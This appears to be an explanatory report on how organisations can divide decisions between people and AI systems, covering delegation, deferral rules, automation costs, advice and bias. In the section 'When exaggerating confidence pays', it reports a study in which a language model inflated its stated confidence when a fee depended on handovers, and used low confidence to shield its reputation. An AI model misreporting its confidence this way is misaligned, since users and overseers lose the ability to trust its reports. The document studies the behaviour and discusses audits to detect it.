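The machine in this trial allocated human effort but did not replace people on any case. In the notation of Raghu and colleagues, the set $S$ of cases decided by the machine was empty, and the machine's score determined whether the effort $k$ on each case was one reading or two. If the machine wrongly gave a woman with cancer a low score, she lost the second reading, but one radiologist could still find the cancer, which would not have been possible if her case had been handed over to the machine.

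The trial also combined allocation with advice. Radiologists could see the risk score, and for higher scores the machine marked suspicious areas on the images. Some or all of the extra detections may have come from this help rather than from dividing the readings. A trial could separate the two effects by using the score only to assign readers and hiding it from them.

Letting the machine clear low-risk images without a radiologist could save more work. Lauritzen and colleagues (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, simulated this on 114,421 past screenings in Denmark. The machine would clear women with low scores and recall those with very high scores for further tests. Radiologists would read the rest, and the simulation used their recorded decisions for those images.

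Under the simulated system, 62.6 per cent of the screenings would have involved no radiologist. The system found 779 of the 1,118 cancers that emerged at screening or before the next one, compared with 791 for the radiologists, and reduced false alarms from 2,107 to 1,578. A screening programme would have to decide whether the reduced workload and fewer false alarms justify finding 12 fewer cancers. It would also need a live trial, because radiologists might read differently once the easy images were gone and cancers made up a larger share of what they saw.

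### Why the last gains in accuracy can cost too much

The results so far concern mistakes, but an organisation also has to pay for the machine and the people. Li and colleagues studied when it is cheapest to automate all of a task, part of it or none. Suppose people would cost $L$ if they did the whole task, and a share $\delta$ of it is work that a machine could learn. If a machine with accuracy $a$ saves a share $r(a)$ of the labour on that part, the total cost is

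$$L\,[1 - \delta\, r(a)] + \kappa(a),$$

where $\kappa(a)$ is the cost of building and running the machine. It is worth improving the machine only as long as the extra labour saved is worth more than the improvement costs.

The cost of a more accurate machine tends to rise steeply because each increase in training data, computation or model size improves accuracy by less than the one before. In an invented example, an insurer's assessors spend time worth 100,000 pounds a year judging photographs of damage. Each time the insurer halves the share of this work left to people, the cost of the machine doubles.

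| Work left to people | Cost of people | Cost of the machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

The insurer does best to leave 10 per cent of the work to people. Cutting this to 1 per cent would cost it more than using no machine at all. But if 100 identical insurers shared one machine and split its cost, leaving 1 per cent to people would be cheapest, at 2,000 pounds per insurer.

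Li and colleagues estimated these costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They trained models with different amounts of data, training and model size. For a task with two possible answers, a small model saved 80 per cent of the labour. With 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and a model 20 times as large, the saving rose only to 91 per cent. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increases raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent, so the larger investment helped more there.

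They then combined these estimates with wage data, a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the occupations, and descriptions of 420 visual tasks produced with the help of a language model. If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8 per cent of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do. Partial automation would account for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4.

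But if firms across the American economy shared a single system for each task, full automation would be cheapest for 95.8 per cent of those wages, and partial automation for most of the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, but their figures support this mainly when firms can't share development costs. An organisation that can buy a suitable system from a supplier may have much less reason to automate only part of a task.

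Dividing the work remains worthwhile for longer when tasks are complex. If systems are shared within each industry, the best choice in the model is to automate almost all the visual work of airport security screeners, who usually choose between a few categories. Only partial automation is best for zoologists, who may have to tell apart more than 250 kinds of animal.

The researchers calculated what would be cheapest and didn't observe what firms did. They assumed that people's working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the machine removes. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of possible diagnoses may still have to examine the whole scan, so the real saving could be smaller.

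The model also requires only that the machine match people's usual error rate, and includes no benefit from reducing mistakes below that rate. This leaves out the main reason for dividing work in the claims example, where people and the machine are better at different categories. If the machine is free and each assessor's decision costs 10 pounds, keeping categories A and D with people costs 5,000 pounds per 1,000 claims and prevents 30 mistakes. This is worthwhile if a mistake costs the insurer more than about 167 pounds.

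## Who should decide on the handover, and how do people respond?

A division of work that looks cheap and accurate in theory still depends on each case reaching the right decision-maker. An assessor can choose which claims to hand to the machine. The machine can decide the claims it is likely to get right and pass the rest to her. Or a manager can assign whole categories of claims in advance by a fixed rule.

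| Who assigns the cases | What they must know | Who could catch a bad assignment |
|---|---|---|
| A person, case by case | Her own chance of error on the case, and roughly how well the machine does on similar ones | She sees every case before handing it over, but nobody questions a case she wrongly keeps |
| The machine, by a deferral rule | Its own chance of error and the person's, estimated from the recorded data | She can return a case deferred by mistake if the system allows it, but nobody sees a case the machine wrongly keeps |
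| A manager, by a fixed rule | Both parties' error rates in each category | The manager, by checking results in each category, and staff if they may make exceptions |

The fixed rule requires the least knowledge, and the organisation can test it before using it. However, it treats an odd claim for a broken windscreen like any other windscreen claim. An assessor who reads each claim first may notice when one is unusual.

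People have fewer chances to correct a machine that works through a long job alone. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that the user's first instructions and final check then matter more.

### Delegation in both directions

A person who assigns cases can keep the ones she is sure of and hand the rest to the machine. Handing over a case she would get wrong can't add a mistake, however poor the machine is. But this rule requires metaknowledge, the knowledge of what she does and doesn't know. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people lacked it.

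An earlier version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), describes two main experiments with 902 online workers. In the first, 449 people classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible answers for each. Some worked alone. Others could pass any image to a neural network and still earned five cents if its answer was right. They knew its overall accuracy but didn't see its answers. In the reverse arrangement, the network passed people every image on which its confidence was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

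| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand images to the network | 74.0% |
| Network alone | 77.0% |
| Network that could defer to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect assigner | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people who couldn't, and they did worse than the network alone. Delegating images at random would also have given an accuracy between 71.7 and 77 per cent. When the network could defer, it achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement on its own result. Deferring made its result worse with only 3 of its 146 human partners.

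People delegated sensibly among the 59 images that at least 70 per cent of people classified correctly, handing over the harder ones more often. But on the other 41, they delegated about 18 per cent of the time, whether a fifth or three fifths of people could classify the image.

The second experiment tested whether people were using a bad strategy or were reluctant to delegate. Its 453 participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to hand over every image rated below 4, and the system did this automatically for a third. Compared with free choice, the advice raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the automatic rule raised it by 2.7 points, which was significant. Neither of these two groups differed significantly in accuracy from the network alone.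 The advised group had largely followed the advice, so reluctance to use a machine doesn't explain the result.

Their certainty ratings were somewhat informative. Those who delegated freely were right on 43 per cent of the images they kept with the lowest certainty and 87 per cent of those they kept with the highest. But the network could not correct the 13 per cent they got wrong with the highest certainty, because they had kept those images. Handing over the uncertain images also helps only if the network does better than people on those images, and its 77 per cent accuracy was an average over all the images.

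The 87 per cent result was partly simulated. People classified all 100 images, and the researchers then replaced their answers with the network's wherever its confidence was high enough, so nobody worked through only the deferred images. The participants were also not specialists, although Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved people's metaknowledge.

### Later evidence

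Some later studies also support letting the machine assign the work. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024) reports that, in drug discovery experiments, results were more than 50 per cent better when an algorithm delegated to people than when people delegated to the algorithm. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI system improved people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

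Language models have been less successful in this role. Studies by Shi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues found that dividing questions by a model's confidence gained almost nothing, or did worse than the better party alone. The network in the 2019 experiments had an average confidence of 76.9 per cent, almost equal to its accuracy, and it had low confidence on many of the images it got wrong. The advantage of machine-led assignment therefore depends on the machine and the task.

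When people assign the decisions themselves, they seem to rely on their general opinion of the machine. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested people on grammar, travel and questions about images. Participants delegated more if they believed the AI system was accurate or trusted automation in general, but their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. In the 2019 survey by Lubars and Tan, willingness to delegate was also more closely associated with trust in the machine than with the risk of the task.

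In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) observed students using a language model assistant to manage a website's posts and users. About half the variation in how much they used it came from differences between students. They weren't significantly less likely to delegate riskier actions, such as deleting a record. Students with the assistant clicked and scrolled less but didn't finish significantly faster. The study measured how much students used the assistant, so it doesn't show whether they delegated the right tasks.

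### Advice compared with handover

An organisation can give people the machine's advice on every case instead of dividing the cases between them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this is better than letting either decide alone. In its model, a person and a machine estimate the same quantity, such as a repair cost, partly from the same evidence. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but treats them as independent. If both estimates relied on the same photograph, the person takes their agreement as confirmation and counts the photograph twice.

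Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of the person's and the machine's evidence, where precision is one divided by the variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what is known before either looks at the case, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ for the person alone and $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$ for the machine alone. For the person with advice, writing $S$ for the sum of the three precisions, it is

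$$\frac{1}{S} + 2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{S^2}.$$

The first term would be the whole error if the two estimates were independent. The second term is the error added by their overlap. The next table gives invented examples with $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$.

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Advice, 30% overlap | Advice, 60% overlap | Advice, 85% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.469 | 0.503 | 0.531 |
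| 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.391 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.433 | impossible |

In the second row, the machine is slightly better than the person. Their evidence overlaps by 60 per cent, so each still has some that the other lacks. If she combined the two estimates perfectly, her error would fall by 0.064. Counting the shared evidence twice adds back 0.024, so her error falls by 0.040, to below the machine's.

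With 85 per cent overlap, the machine can tell her little that is new. Perfect combination would gain only 0.028, while double counting costs 0.046, so the advice makes her worse than she was alone. In general, advice can't beat both parties once the overlap exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)},$$

which is 75 per cent here. Beyond that point, the organisation should leave the decision to whichever party is more accurate alone. (The last cell is impossible because a machine with one and a half times the person's evidence can't share 85 per cent of it with her.)

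The best arrangement can therefore change as the machine improves. With 60 per cent overlap, advice from the weakest machine makes decisions slightly worse and advice from the middle one improves them, but the strongest machine should decide alone. This may be one reason why the joint decisions in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis were worse than the machine's own when the machine was better than people. In the model, a person who combined the estimates perfectly would never do worse than the machine. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to allow for overlap and training machines to predict what people miss.

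An insurer could estimate $\lambda$ from past claims with known repair costs, by regressing the machine's errors on those of assessors who hadn't seen its answers. If the model holds, the slope is the overlap. But the results are theoretical, and real assessors may misjudge how accurate the machine is.

### What each arrangement requires of stated confidence

A fixed rule uses only measured error rates, not stated confidence. If a person assigns the cases, she has to be more confident about the ones she would get right than the ones she would get wrong. A deferral rule needs estimates good enough to show whether the expert or the machine is more likely to be right on each case.

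Advice is more demanding, because the person has to combine the machine's confidence with her own knowledge. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one study in which people did better when the machine's confidence was skewed away from its accuracy. In another, stated confidence helped people equally whether or not it was calibrated.

One explanation is that ordinary calibration does not account for what the person knows. Suppose a machine gives every patient in a group a 70 per cent chance of being ill, and 70 per cent of them are. A doctor who has examined them is worried about half. Of those, 90 per cent are ill, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The machine's figure is calibrated for the whole group but wrong for both halves. To guide this doctor reliably, it would have to be calibrated separately for the patients she is worried about and for the rest.

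An organisation can also use a formula to combine the two answers, instead of leaving this to the person. A common formula assumes that the answers are independent once the right answer is known, so it too can count shared evidence twice. Suppose a model that makes ideal use of an image gives "yes" an 80 per cent chance. A person who sees only the same image, and is right 80 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct, also says "yes". The formula raises the chance to 94 per cent, but it should stay at 80 because her answer adds no information.

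Nalisnick and colleagues tested this formula on photographs that 145 people had classified. The best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions. Better calibration of the model did improve the combined result in a simulation with skin lesions, where the model saw only the image and the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

### When exaggerating confidence pays

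A supplier that earns a fee for each handover gains from exaggerated confidence, just as it can gain from designing a machine for wider use. Arghal and colleagues also tested how well their language model judged its own accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When they asked for its confidence, it reported 82.2 per cent on average but answered 72.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points, when the confidence it reported affected whether a user would hand over the question and pay it a fee.

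Its confidence also became less useful for choosing cases. The gap between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points. When it was at least 90 per cent confident, it was right 86.8 per cent of the time without the fee and 74.0 per cent with it.

A single failure can't show that a machine's stated confidence is exaggerated, but random audits can, by counting failures over many cases. In 100 audited answers given with 90 per cent confidence, a machine that reported its confidence accurately would make about 10 mistakes, with a standard error of 3. A machine that was right only 74 per cent of the time would make about 26.

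The audits should include cases that the machine advised the user not to hand over. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user sees how the machine performs only if she delegates, so a machine that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. Their language model seldom reported low confidence on tasks it would probably get right, which is more harmful than exaggerating its confidence.

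Adjusting the reports after an audit won't restore the information they have lost, so the organisation could also tie part of the supplier's pay to the accuracy of its confidence reports. The user in Arghal and colleagues' model can't do this, but a large customer may be able to negotiate it.

### When deferral passes on the experts' bias

Deferring a case to an expert replaces the machine's bias with the expert's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of an insurer's honest claimants belong to a minority group. The machine wrongly refuses 12 per cent of their claims and 8 per cent of other honest claimants'. Human assessors wrongly refuse 20 per cent of the minority's claims and 3 per cent of the others'. The machine is less confident about the minority's claims, so it defers half of them and a fifth of the others. For simplicity, assume that within each group, the machine and the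 assessors each have the same error rate on deferred claims as on the rest.

| Wrongly refused | Minority group | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 12% | 8% | 8.4% |
| Machine with deferral | 16% | 7% | 7.9% |

The overall error rate falls, but the gap between the groups grows from 4 to 9 points. A manager who checked only the overall rate would think deferral had worked. The system's choice of which cases to defer can also widen the gap, even when the experts are less biased than the machine. This happened in Mozannar and Sontag's simulation of content moderation.

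Deferral rules can unintentionally concentrate on one kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10 per cent of all images, they deferred 38 to 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it would have appeared in 12 to 16 per cent of the deferred ones. If radiologists tended to miss it, their errors would then affect a large share of the patients who had it.

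An organisation can check for this by recording the machine's answers on deferred cases and comparing the machine's errors with the expert's for each group. It should hide those answers until the expert has decided, because people who see the model's prediction on a deferred case can be drawn towards it, as they were in a study by Bondi and colleagues that Pesenti and colleagues cite. The organisation can also send experts a random sample of the cases the machine keeps, to learn whether they would do better on them. Some of the reference answers have to come from later outcomes or from outside the profession, or the audit could miss a bias that the experts share.

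### When the remaining cases change the experts

People can also become less accurate because of the mix of cases they receive, even if no single case is harder than before. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 226 online participants, who each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 50 per cent of the images for one group, 90 per cent for another and 10 per cent for the third. All the images came from the same two pools, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

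Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 79 per cent of the time when these were rare, 72 per cent when they made up half the images, and 62 per cent when they made up nine tenths. Participants in both unbalanced groups did worse on the class they saw most. Overall accuracy was 75 per cent in the balanced group and about 65 per cent in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly during the session, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

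The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced one, the longer the run of identical answers before a participant switched, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation is tentative.

Earlier research on visual search found the opposite pattern, in which people miss rare things. Researchers have seen this among airport screeners and in breast-cancer screening, so a radiologist might respond differently from the participants in the galaxy study. An organisation that predicts the team's accuracy from records made before the split could therefore estimate it too high or too low.

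Monitoring can reveal such a change, but it takes many cases. An organisation using the same test as for approving a category would need about 260 checked cases from before the split and another 260 from after it to detect a fall from 75 to 65 per cent. Both sets should contain the same kinds of cases.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. An organisation could also add cases from the less common class. If 90 of 100 deferred cases belong to one class, adding 50 from the other reduces the first class's share to 60 per cent, but people then have 150 cases to judge instead of 100. Feedback from audits might take less work. The participants in the galaxy study never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not find out that a long run of the same answer was correct.
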